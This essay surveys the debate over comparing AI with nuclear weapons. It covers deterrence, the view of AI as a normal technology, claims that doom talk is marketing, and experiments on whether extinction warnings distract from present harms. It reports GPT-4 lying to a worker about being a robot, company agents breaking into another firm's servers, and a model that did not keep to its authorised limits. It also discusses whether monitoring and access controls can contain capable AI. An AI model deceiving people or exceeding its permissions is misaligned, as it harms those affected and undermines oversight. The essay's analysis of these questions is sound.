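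Hendrycks and his co-authors conclude that rivals would not wait for this to happen, so they propose deterrence by sabotage. *Lessons from the Cold War*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the proposal as modelled on mutual assured destruction, but the resemblance is loose. In the Cold War, each side deterred the other from using weapons that both already had, whereas this proposal would deter a state from building something by threatening to sabotage it first. The closest nuclear precedent is the bombing of Iran's enrichment plants. Horowitz and Kahn cite those air strikes to show how unusual nuclear weapons are, but the strikes could equally show what AI will provoke.

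Horowitz and Kahn concede that a breakthrough in superintelligence might give AI a threshold, because its creator could gain a lasting advantage. But they call superintelligence an ambiguous and unproven concept and point out that AI is strategically valuable well before it reaches that level. The concession matters because people who predict a decisive lead usually have superintelligence, or something close to it, in mind. Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work, to bring a "decisive and overwhelming military advantage". Perry World House's sceptical essay *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* quotes him as an example of visions hardly more reassuring than a robot apocalypse. Another sceptic, Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, expects AGI to add to the existing security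 landscape, like earlier innovations that don't destroy things by physical force.

Neither side has evidence comparable to Hiroshima, and neither could have it yet. Horowitz and Kahn describe existing AI. Their argument about strategic value is persuasive against people who talk as if today's models were bombs, but it does little to weaken the forecast in *Superintelligence Strategy*.

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan deny that even AGI would bring a sudden shift in power. In *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI Snake Oil in May 2025, they call nuclear weapons an "anti-analogy". The Manhattan Project's success was unmistakable, because a bomb either explodes or it doesn't, and it had immediate consequences. They expect the arrival of AGI to be neither unmistakable nor immediately consequential. People already disagreed about whether OpenAI's then-new model o3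 counted as AGI, and the answer made little practical difference.

They also doubt that any country could keep a lead in AI. Hundreds of thousands of people know how to build it, most of them work for private companies, and secrets leak at that scale. At the time, they estimated that Chinese companies were at most six to twelve months behind American ones. Following the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, they argue that a country's power comes from how widely its firms and offices use an invention, which depends on things like cloud computing and trained workers.

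The argument applies better to economic growth than to war. The United States destroyed Hiroshima before atomic energy had spread through its economy. If AI's military value lies in better logistics and planning, Ding's point applies to war too, because armies adopt such improvements slowly. But a handful of specialists could use the world's best hacking system without waiting for the rest of the military to adopt it.

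### How slowly a normal technology spreads

The theory behind this confidence appeared a month earlier in Narayanan and Kapoor's long essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. Because the title has caused some confusion, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) explains that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. Electricity and the internet are normal in their sense. They mean that AI is a tool, that people can and should stay in control of it, and that this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

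In the original essay, they divide the path from research to social change into steps, and they think that something slows down each of them:

1. Invention. Researchers find new methods, such as large language models. Progress here can be quick, but cost and hardware limit it, and so does fashion. For decades, most of the field neglected the neural networks on which AI now runs.
2. Innovation. Companies turn the methods into products. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess in hours because it could play against itself and lose without harming anyone. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but it took more than two decades, because their mistakes can kill.
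3. Adoption. A person or a firm decides to use the product, and has to change its habits and learn what goes wrong.
4. Diffusion. Use spreads through society, while companies, laws and customs change to accommodate it. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station. The gains came when they redesigned whole factories around production lines.

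One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples of slow adoption comes from medicine. Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. One of the inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the tool was partly predicting sepsis from its treatment. Narayanan and Kapoor think such mistakes, and the rules regulators write to catch them, will keep AI out of the most consequential decisions for a long time.

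They are equally wary of headline figures about use. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but that use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Those figures are now old, but the distinction between how many people use AI and how much they use it is still useful, because a company can release a product to a billion people in a day before anyone has worked out what to do with it.

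Narayanan and Kapoor say the argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, because they think both the benefits and the dangers come mainly from the steps after research. If they are right, AI differs from nuclear weapons in a relevant way. Nuclear weapons changed the world once a government had built the bomb and a way to deliver it, before anyone else adopted the technology.

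### Why they expect people to stay in control

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability, what a system can do, from power, what people let it do. They accept that capability will keep growing, but power depends on choices such as whether to give a program a bank account or the password to a dam's controls. Companies have reasons to be careful with these choices, since a system that often goes wrong is bad for business. Waymo was the most cautious of the self-driving car companies they examine, and it has done best. Cruise lost its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

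They argue that requiring a person to approve every action would make automation pointless, and that people can instead control AI with methods engineers already use: audits, constant monitoring, circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a limit, and the rule that a program should have access only to what it needs for its task. They expect more and more human work to consist of supervising machines in this way.

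They acknowledge that social media is an exception. Under pressure from TikTok, social media companies have made their feeds rely more on recommendation algorithms, and neither markets nor regulators have done much about the harm that critics attribute to these feeds. Such harm is harder to prove than the harm from a car crash, which everyone can see. Some uses of AI will resemble social media, so the car industry's good behaviour is only moderately reassuring.

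Narayanan and Kapoor keep one nuclear comparison, saying that nuclear power is the right analogy for accidents with otherwise harmless AI. States did not race to build unsafe power stations the way they raced to build weapons, because an unsafe station mostly harms the country that builds it, and nuclear power met a fierce public backlash in many places. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise see no strong reason for countries to compete in careless use of AI. Chernobyl only partly supports this argument. The Soviet Union suffered most, but fallout reached much of Europe, and the British government restricted sales of some Welsh sheep until 2012. Faulty software can also harm other countries, since it crosses borders more easily than fallout does.

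The essay also leaves out military AI, because it involves classified capabilities and would need a deeper analysis. That is a fair limit for two civilians to set, but it excludes the uses that most often prompt the nuclear comparison, so the essay does not prove that AI cannot transform war.

### The fastest adopters

In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander and his colleagues reply that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, but the most aggressive ones will determine how fast AI spreads. The group is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes people within a few years. Hospitals may still have no good AI tool for predicting sepsis, but 76 per cent of doctors in one study used ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions, mostly without a hospital committee discussing it first. In another study,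 the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year.

These figures show that people adopt a chatbot far more easily than they rewire a factory. They show less about who controls decisions, because a doctor who asks ChatGPT for a second opinion still signs the prescription. AI use can spread quickly without taking authority away from people, at least while they keep checking its answers.

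Alexander and his colleagues make a better argument when they name the adopters who matter most to them: the AI companies themselves, the government and the armed forces. An AI company can use its newest model to help build the next one without a salesman, a training course or an outside regulator's approval. If recursive self-improvement begins, it will begin in these companies, and the slow steps of adoption that held back electricity will hardly apply. Alexander and his colleagues agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that progress would be gradual in the sense of having no sudden break, but they remark that the slope of Everest has no break either and "you still wouldn't want to ski down it".

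They accept that audits and monitoring may work to control AI while it is about as capable as people, and could buy time. They expect these methods to fail once AI is more capable than that, because ordinary computer security assumes opponents with limited skill and patience. A government that fears foreign spies can't rely on good passwords alone and also has to ask whether its own staff are loyal. Similarly, they argue, people who rely on a very capable AI system will have to know what it is trying to do, because limiting its access won't be enough.

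Whether the comparison with spies is fair depends on whether such systems arrive. Narayanan and Kapoor think that people equipped with AI will keep pace with AI on its own in most areas outside games. In 2025 they predicted, as a test of their view, that AI would not meaningfully outdo trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Alexander and his colleagues see no reason why the limit of the possible should be at the human level. They note that record-holders keep losing their records to people with more talent or better tools. This is a reasonable point, but it doesn't show how much further improvement is possible.

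The two camps also disagree about whether nuclear war is a different kind of risk from an AI catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk "speculative" if further research might reveal that it was zero all along. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid called YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of striking Earth in 2032, before better measurements settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor count a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals as speculative, but not nuclear war, because no further measurement will reveal whether leaders will blunder into one. Alexander's group answers that nobody can attach an objective number to nuclear war either. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of the forecasters put the chance of one before 2050 at 16 per cent or less, and another quarter at 40 per cent or more.

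The reply shows that both risks are hard to estimate, but the danger from nuclear weapons is still better established. Nuclear weapons exist, and everyone knows how they would kill people, while some of the steps between an AI system and a catastrophe are still conjecture. That is a good reason to be less sure of the danger from AI, but not to ignore it. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend several precautions that would help even if they are wrong, such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, though Alexander's group reads their essay as a case for acting as if there were no danger.

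### Attackers don't need to wait

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) calls the essay one of the wisest things he has read about AI, but he doubts that its theory covers everything. He finds that the economy has fit the theory so far. Three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, American growth was average, unemployment was below 5 per cent, and employment and wages were rising even for radiologists, whom many people had expected AI to replace. He then asks what follows if the essay is wrong. The first country to build self-improving AI might gain a durable advantage over all others. This would have no precedent among normal technologies, since cars changed the world but, he writes, "they did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses".

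Kapoor and Narayanan answered Thompson the same month, again through the Knight First Amendment Institute. By their account, his main worry is that AI develops dangerous abilities that even its makers do not foresee, for example in hacking and biology, and that this would justify extraordinary measures by governments. They grant that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". The slow diffusion that protects jobs therefore gives no protection against a criminal who downloads a model and uses it within a day.

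Kapoor and Narayanan present this as a clarification, and to some extent it is, since their 2025 essay had already treated misuse separately. But many readers took "normal technology" to mean that everything about AI would be slow, and the essay's claim that risks arise mainly from deployment encouraged that reading. Their argument about misuse now depends on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more.

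Kapoor and Narayanan draw their evidence mostly from computer security. For years, programs such as fuzzers, which bombard software with random input until it breaks, have found flaws on a scale that no human could match. Anyone can download them, and they have become standard tools of defence because defenders know their own systems best and can repair them. In the early days of the internet, teenagers brought down leading shopping sites and search engines before companies learned to protect themselves. Kapoor and Narayanan expect similar trouble again and say that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk. They want governments to invest in resilience, and they oppose copying nuclear nonproliferation, partly because AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium.

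Nuclear weapons are a useful contrast because defence never caught up with them. No country can reliably shoot down a large missile attack, so the nuclear powers have relied on the threat of retaliation. That threat works poorly against an anonymous hacker or a terrorist with no territory to lose. If AI gives attackers an advantage as lasting as the one missiles have, its peaceful uses and its slow spread through offices will be irrelevant. The history of successful software patches gives some reason to think AI won't give attackers such an advantage, at least in hacking. Protecting people against a new virus takes longer than patching software, which is why Kapoor and Narayanan would place defences against biological attack at the stage where an attacker has to buy materials and equipment.

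### The theory in late 2026

Narayanan (2026) now attaches an explicit condition to the theory he developed with Kapoor. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July lecture to machine-learning researchers, he said that the theory is correct "unless and until" some break with the past occurs, for instance through recursive self-improvement. He takes that possibility seriously, though he isn't "particularly losing sleep over it", and he doubts that any laboratory achievement could suddenly put everyone out of work. He and Kapoor had already admitted in 2025 that they could be wrong about self-improvement, but much less prominently.

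In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organisation in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). The organisation's first listed question is how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. They now expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still expect slow-moving people and institutions to limit its effects. They criticise AI executives who talk as if superintelligence would overcome every obstacle, and find the same assumption among some of the industry's fiercest critics, who put all their effort into slowing the technology down.

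Narayanan and Kapoor's own tests suggest that AI cannot yet do open-ended research on AI. They had AI agents write research papers, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers. *At a glance* describes this as early evidence from two case studies, which is too little to show a trend. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that AI has improved rapidly at tasks where a computer can check the answer, and a good deal of AI research consists of such tasks. They plan to repeat the tests regularly as the models improve.

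## The charge that nuclear talk advertises the AI industry

Narayanan and Kapoor complain that AI executives talk as if superintelligence would overcome every obstacle. Other critics think the executives talk this way because it is profitable, and that a company head who compares AI with nuclear weapons is advertising AI.

In June 2026 the computer scientist Cal Newport accused AI companies of "doom trolling" in *Dear AI Companies*, a response to an Anthropic report on AI systems that might improve themselves beyond human control. He imagined the Ford Motor Company publishing a slick report to warn that its pickup trucks may burst into flames, and that it can't do anything about this while less cautious carmakers exist. He thinks AI companies do much the same.

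The comparison with Ford also shows why the trick might work for AI and not for trucks. A truck that catches fire is no better at pulling a trailer, but a program that can break into a power grid must be very good with computers. Because the program's danger and usefulness come from the same ability, a warning about the danger can help to sell the program.

Put together from several critics, the mechanism goes roughly like this:

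1. A company head says that AI could be as dangerous as nuclear war.
2. Listeners conclude that AI must be about as powerful as a bomb, or soon will be.
3. Investors want a share of anything so powerful, and customers worry that their competitors will get it first.
4. Officials decide that they can't ignore it.
5. The people who build AI seem to understand the danger best, so officials ask them how to regulate it.

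Comparing AI to nuclear weapons can advertise the industry even if the danger isn't real and the speaker is sincere, though critics often assume he is lying.

In the Los Angeles Times' *Afraid of AI?* (2023), the technology columnist Brian Merchant argued that frightening customers is no problem for a company that sells "the fearsome power that your service promises". He thought fear would make the public curious enough to try a chatbot, but that OpenAI would earn most of its money from large companies, which buy because they are afraid of missing out. He cited the historian David Noble, who found that managers in the 1970s and 1980s often automated their factories for the same reason, whether or not the machines turned out to be useful. Merchant did not deny that OpenAI's systems could do amazing or unsettling things.

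Cheryl Rofer, a retired nuclear scientist, objected to the 2023 statement that put extinction from AI beside nuclear war. "This is a 'look at me' by software people," she wrote in a post quoted in Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023). She called the claim of extinction "BS" and said global warming and nuclear weapons are risks that already exist. She seems to object more to people in software claiming an importance they haven't earned than to any attempt to sell AI.

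Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, told a Berlin audience that there was no evidence that AI was close to malevolent superintelligence (Meyer, 2023, *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized*). She has also said that "ghost stories are contagious" and that people find it exciting to be afraid (MIT Technology Review, via OODA Loop). If she is right, the fear can spread without anyone planning a campaign.

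Bender goes further than the others, saying that AI's boosters and doomsayers hardly differ because both call AI inevitable, imminent and enormously powerful. On Bender and Hanna's podcast about Sanders, their guest Maréchal said that Silicon Valley presents replacing workers as both wonderful and terrifying, and either way as something nobody should try to stop. Bender suspected that Sanders had given in to the temptation to be the hero who saves humanity.

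Bender thinks even the name "artificial intelligence" is a sales pitch. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), she argues that the researchers who coined the term for a 1956 summer project needed a label that would tie together unrelated problems and appeal to a funder. Companies now use it for chess programs, protein models and chatbots, which makes separate systems look like one machine that can learn anything. This is a fair objection to the sentence "AI is like nuclear weapons", which doesn't specify which AI, but it has less force against a warning about one named model.

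By 2026 the charge had become common. According to Tech Policy Lab's summary of a BBC report from that May, "Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them", critics see the companies' warnings as a distraction from harm the companies are already doing. In *AI doomsaying*, a Mint columnist argues that AI leaders tell frightening stories so that investors will buy all the shares in their coming public listings. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, likewise argues that stories of rogue AI agents bring press coverage and impress investors.

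### When critics repeat the sales pitch

Critics can also advertise a product by accident. In 2021 Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's boasts but presents them as dangers. The company promises that its product will transform the world, and the critic agrees but says the change will be terrible. The exaggeration then seems more credible because someone outside the company has repeated it.

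In a good example from social media, many people believed that Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that had obtained Facebook users' data, had swung the Brexit vote and the 2016 American election. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, by the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, cites the journalist Joseph Bernstein's reply that such alarm supported Facebook's sales pitch, since advertisers would love a machine that can persuade anyone of anything. Britain's data-protection regulator later found that the consultancy had mostly used well-known methods, and that some of its staff had worried about its boasts.

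Something similar happened with GPT-4, a model that OpenAI released in 2023. In a test, the model got a worker on an odd-jobs website to solve a puzzle meant to keep computer programs out, and it claimed to have poor eyesight when the worker asked whether it was a robot. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has retold the story as a warning. Quanta Magazine (2026) points out that his version closely follows OpenAI's own safety document, which left out the prompts and help that people had given the model. The magazine suggests that companies volunteer such stories because they are excellent advertising. (Some disclosure is no longer voluntary, because of California's SB 53.)

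Vinsel's point applies to anyone who takes a company's claims on trust, including critics who assume that AI can already replace most workers. But repeating a claim is hype only if the claim is exaggerated, so a critic who has checked that a product works as its maker says isn't hyping it, even if the maker is pleased.

### Baptists and bootleggers

Optimists also accuse AI companies of profiting from fear, but they think the profit comes from regulation. In his essay, Andreessen borrows an idea from the economist Bruce Yandle, who noticed that laws against selling alcohol on Sundays had two groups of supporters. Baptists supported the laws for moral reasons, which made the laws respectable, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because they made money when the legal shops had to close for the day.

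In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are people who sincerely believe that AI could destroy humanity. The bootleggers are executives who would gain if regulation created "a cartel of government-blessed A.I. vendors" (quoted by Meyer), safe from start-ups and open-source competitors. Andreessen thinks the bootleggers usually win. His example is the American banking reforms after the 2008 crisis, which were supposed to deal with banks that were too big to fail but left the biggest ones bigger.

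In October 2023, LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei by name of attempting regulatory capture, which means getting rules written to suit the companies they are meant to restrain. He was especially worried about limits on open-weight models, which Meta, then his employer, was publishing. Huang told Axios (*Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist*) that some companies hope for "regulations to their advantage", but he didn't name any.

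In September 2026 Huang gave a different explanation, telling a Goldman Sachs conference that people were talking so much about cybersecurity because security firms had new products coming out, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*. He thought the easiest way for them to find buyers was "to create a problem". Huang, whose company sells most of the chips that AI runs on, was making Merchant's argument about security software.

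### Which firms gain and which lose

Critics of the AI industry say that nuclear talk helps AI companies, while optimists say it hurts them. Both can be right, because the companies don't all sell the same product.

A company that sells access to a closed model has the most to gain from the nuclear comparison. Talk of enormous power helps it raise money, and it can afford the lawyers and safety staff that a licence would require. Start-ups would find a licence much harder to get, which would also hurt venture capital firms like Andreessen's that invest in them. A developer of open-weight models has even more to fear, because it can't recall a model that regulators decide is dangerous.

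Nvidia supplies OpenAI and Anthropic, so it profits when investors believe that AI is immensely powerful, but it loses sales when governments believe the same thing and restrict chip exports. Huang also says that fear discourages workers and companies from using AI. Security firms gain if fear of hacking spreads, and AI companies can too. *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, in The Straits Times, describes how Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model was too dangerous for general release and gave selected companies access so that they could repair their software first.

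The same warning can also please investors and alienate voters, though nuclear talk probably explains only a small part of the backlash against data centres. Fortune (2026) reports that American opinion turned against them in February and March 2026, and that in two polls at least 71 per cent opposed having one nearby, more than oppose a nuclear plant. In another survey, 77 per cent were worried about their electricity bills, a concern unrelated to extinction. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its possible concerns about AI.

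Governments have proved a more direct risk to companies that issue warnings. Anthropic has warned about the dangers of AI more loudly than most, and in June 2026 it suspended access to two of its best models because of export controls. If Anthropic meant its warnings to win friendly regulation, they had not worked well by then.

### What the charge predicts

If nuclear talk is mainly advertising, one would expect several things:

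- Most of the people who issue warnings profit when AI looks powerful.
- Companies talk about dangers that make their products look powerful, and say little about faults that make them look shoddy.
- They ask for rules that burden their rivals more than themselves.
- They stop short of anything that costs them much money.

The idea that AI could destroy humanity is much older than the AI companies, although Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, presents it as a story that the industry itself has imposed. Alan Turing said in 1951, when there was no AI industry to promote, that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. Among the best-known people who worry about AI today, Yoshua Bengio is a university professor, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September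 2026 and wrote that his colleagues earnestly believed AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. "This is not a marketing stunt," he added. According to NDTV, he left before his shares in the company had vested.

People without a product to sell can still have interests in the debate. The Inquirer reports that wealthy technology donors have spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade on groups that warn of existential risk, which Weiss-Blatt calls "Panic-as-a-Business". Some of the donors also invest in AI. Jaan Tallinn, for example, co-founded the Future of Life Institute and led Anthropic's first large funding round. But not everyone who is worried has such interests, and people with nothing to sell disagree among themselves. Rofer is sceptical, as is a RAND Corporation researcher who writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that he finds nuclear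 war a more tangible concern than AI doom.

A sincere warning can also work as an advertisement. Eliezer Yudkowsky has spent two decades warning about superintelligence and wants governments to stop its development. In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI and had helped DeepMind get funding. Yudkowsky's case is probably better evidence than any executive's speech that warnings can promote the industry, as the critics claim, but it gives them no reason to doubt his sincerity. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, makes only the weaker, well-supported claim that warnings can double as a sales pitch.

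The critics have a stronger argument about what companies choose to talk about. The journalist Natasha Lomas, whom Salon quotes, noticed that executives were happy to join together to talk about extinction but much more reluctant to discuss the harm their tools were already doing. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* adds that other industries accused of causing harm usually ask for more research, and that even the nuclear energy industry always played down its risks. The contrast is real, but it has an innocent explanation too, since someone who honestly expects a catastrophe will also spend less time on smaller problems.

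AI companies have a mixed record on regulation. In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate for an agency to license the most powerful models, but he also suggested that OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the planned AI law there. That fits the suspicion that he preferred rules about future dangers to rules about his current product. But OpenAI also opposed California's SB 1047, which dealt with the same catastrophic risks it had warned about. In 2025 its president, Greg Brockman, joined Andreessen Horowitz in funding a political campaign group that opposes strict AI laws, which is odd if OpenAI's leaders want regulation because they would profit from it. Anthropic has supported regulation more consistently, including SB 53, which puts its heaviest duties on large companies like itself.

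### The pauses of 2026

The critics' charge should be easiest to test when a warning costs the company money. In 2019 OpenAI held back an earlier model, GPT-2, as too dangerous to release. The Straits Times points out that when the company later released the model, nothing happened except that people became more curious about OpenAI. But the delay cost OpenAI very little, because it had hardly anything to sell at the time.

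The delays of 2026 were more expensive. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into another company's servers in July, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). In September OpenAI stopped further training and testing of its most capable models with outside tools. It then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. Reuters, relaying the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do in internal tests.

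OpenAI gave up a product launch days after Anthropic had released a new model, which counts against the idea that the warnings are nothing but marketing. A company that cared only about looking dangerous could have issued the warning and released its model anyway.

But the pauses don't show that OpenAI believes AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons. Its agents had just broken into somebody else's servers, so it had to worry about lawsuits and regulators, and customers don't want a model that ignores its limits. The August pause was also short, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Investors don't seem to have minded much. The day after the report about the shelved model, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was trying to raise money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. That would fit Merchant's argument, although the company's fast-growing revenue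 could also explain it.

Newport wouldn't accept a pause as proof of sincerity. He argues that companies that really expected disaster would stop for good and do everything they could to stop the others, while companies that don't expect it are making millions of people anxious for the benefit of a few shareholders. Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer who has worked on nuclear safety, would hold companies that use the comparison to nuclear safety standards. Newport's argument overlooks people who build something they fear because they are more afraid of somebody else building it first. Szilard pressed the American government to work on an atomic bomb because he thought Germany might get one. AI companies have an obvious motive to reason as he did, and that reasoning may well be an excuse, but continuing to build AI doesn't prove that they think it is safe.

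### Why a motive doesn't settle the matter

A statement supports a claim only if the speaker is more likely to make it when the claim is true than when it is false. If a company head is just as likely to compare AI with nuclear weapons whether or not the comparison is true, listeners should believe it exactly as much after hearing him as before. That is a good reason to ignore him, but it doesn't make the comparison any less likely to be true.

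The same reasoning applies to people who reject the comparison. Huang would probably call the danger nonsense whether or not it was real, because fewer restrictions mean more chip sales. Andreessen's firm invests in start-ups that regulation might hurt, and LeCun worked for a company that was giving its models away. Bender and Hanna are selling a book, *The AI Con*, though much less money is at stake. But an interest doesn't prove that someone is insincere. Erik Gordon, a business professor whom Axios quotes, thinks Huang is promoting his own investments but is also a genuine optimist.

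Motives matter less when other people can easily check a claim. The Straits Times column treats Anthropic's announcement of Mythos as marketing, yet it calls the company's evidence "unsettling", because the model had found previously unknown flaws in several operating systems. These views are compatible, since the makers of those systems can check the flaws themselves without trusting Anthropic. Nobody can check a forecast of extinction in this way, so people have to rely more on the forecaster's judgement and honesty.

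The nuclear age had its own self-interested warnings. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force and the companies that built its missiles stood to gain from the belief that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By the end of 1961, satellite photographs had disproved this by showing that the Soviet Union had only a handful, though each of them could have destroyed a city.

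## The charge that nuclear talk distracts from present harms

Many critics of the industry think that talk of AI and nuclear war, even when sincere, draws attention away from the people AI systems already harm. In the BBC interview that Tech Policy Lab relays, Bender said AI companies are telling the public to "look over here" and ignore the environmental destruction and the exploited workers. Some optimists make the same charge. According to Wodecki, LeCun argued at Cannes that a focus on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something about as bad) would overshadow real harms.

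One of the best-known statements of the charge came in March 2023, after the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. A few days later DAIR (2023), the research institute where Hanna works, published a reply whose authors had also written "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought the letter's speculation about "powerful digital minds" overshadowed them.

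They complained that the letter addressed none of the harm already under way: companies exploiting workers and taking people's data to build their products, synthetic media spreading, and power collecting in a few hands. They wanted laws that make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products do. They also wanted a say for the people most affected, including migrants under automated surveillance at borders and workers traumatised by filtering the output of AI systems. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper, told Reuters in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have".

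The pause letter didn't mention nuclear weapons, and most of the evidence about distraction concerns talk of extinction in general. But if talk of extinction makes other harms look small, comparing AI with nuclear war presumably does too.

### Thirty hours in a cell

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters, for stealing watches from a shop. Facial recognition software had matched his old driving-licence photograph to a blurry security camera picture. He spent about 30 hours in custody for a theft he had nothing to do with. In 2024 the city paid him $300,000 and agreed that its officers would no longer arrest anyone based on a face match alone.

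Bender and Hanna's 2023 Scientific American essay, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, opens with a list of harms: wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography. AI errors don't affect everyone equally. In KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, Hanna cites a study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru of programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The programs misclassified fewer than one in a hundred lighter-skinned men, but the worst of them misclassified a third of darker-skinned women. Guessing someone's sex is a different task from matching a face to a name, so the study doesn't explain Williams's arrest. Buolamwini (2019) told a congressional committee about bias in a product already on the market, and about companies' hostility to her for publishing her findings.

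Nobody would call what happened to Williams trivial, but thirty hours in a cell is hard to keep in view beside a war that could kill hundreds of millions of people. The argument at its strongest goes roughly like this:

1. Public attention, research money and lawmakers' time are limited.
2. Someone who compares AI with nuclear war is saying that AI could kill millions of people, perhaps everyone.
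3. Beside that, a wrongful arrest or an underpaid worker looks minor, even to people who would otherwise have done something about it.
4. So present harms get less attention, money and time than they would have had without the comparison.

The first three steps are plausible, but they don't guarantee the last. Someone who reads an article about AI and extinction may read less about football that day and just as much about facial recognition. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that one worry about AI may even lead to another. The effect may also differ between the public, lawmakers and funders, because a voter can worry about many things at once, while a committee has limited time.

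### Distracting the public

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the charge in three online experiments with 10,800 members of the public. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June, and balanced the samples for gender and ideology.

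Hoes and Gilardi had one group read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read about immediate risks, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style would not affect the answers. In the last and largest experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how much it would matter if it happened.

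People who read the headlines about extinction rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently rate immediate harms lower. In the first experiment they rated AI as slightly more capable of causing those too, though in the last experiment this effect was weaker and might have been due to chance. Participants in the last experiment also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

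One result favoured the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and testing that many will probably produce a few striking results by chance. After they corrected for this, the drop narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). In the last experiment, the rating was instead 0.11 points higher, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The margin of error is about 0.3 points either way, so a drop as large as the earlier one looks unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

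Hoes referred to "sci-fi doom" when she announced the result online, so she was hardly trying to defend people who warn of extinction. In a University of Zurich press release, she said that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". This claim is more cautious than the article's title and closer to what the experiments can support.

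Participants read five headlines and answered immediately, so the experiments can't show what a year of such headlines does. A rating scale also lets people say they are very worried about everything at once, so the ratings may not reveal priorities very well. In the last experiment, participants rated the impact of existential outcomes about the same as that of immediate ones, which would be odd if they were weighing extinction against bias. The experiments also can't show what happens when a newspaper drops a story about a wrongful arrest to make room for one about extinction, and its readers don't find out about the arrest.

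The audience has also changed since 2024. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic that September, when millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely put numbers on the risk of extinction. No other team seems to have replicated the study so far, and no experiment seems to have tested the nuclear wording itself. Such an experiment would be easy to design, with two groups reading the same warning and only one group's version including the nuclear comparison.

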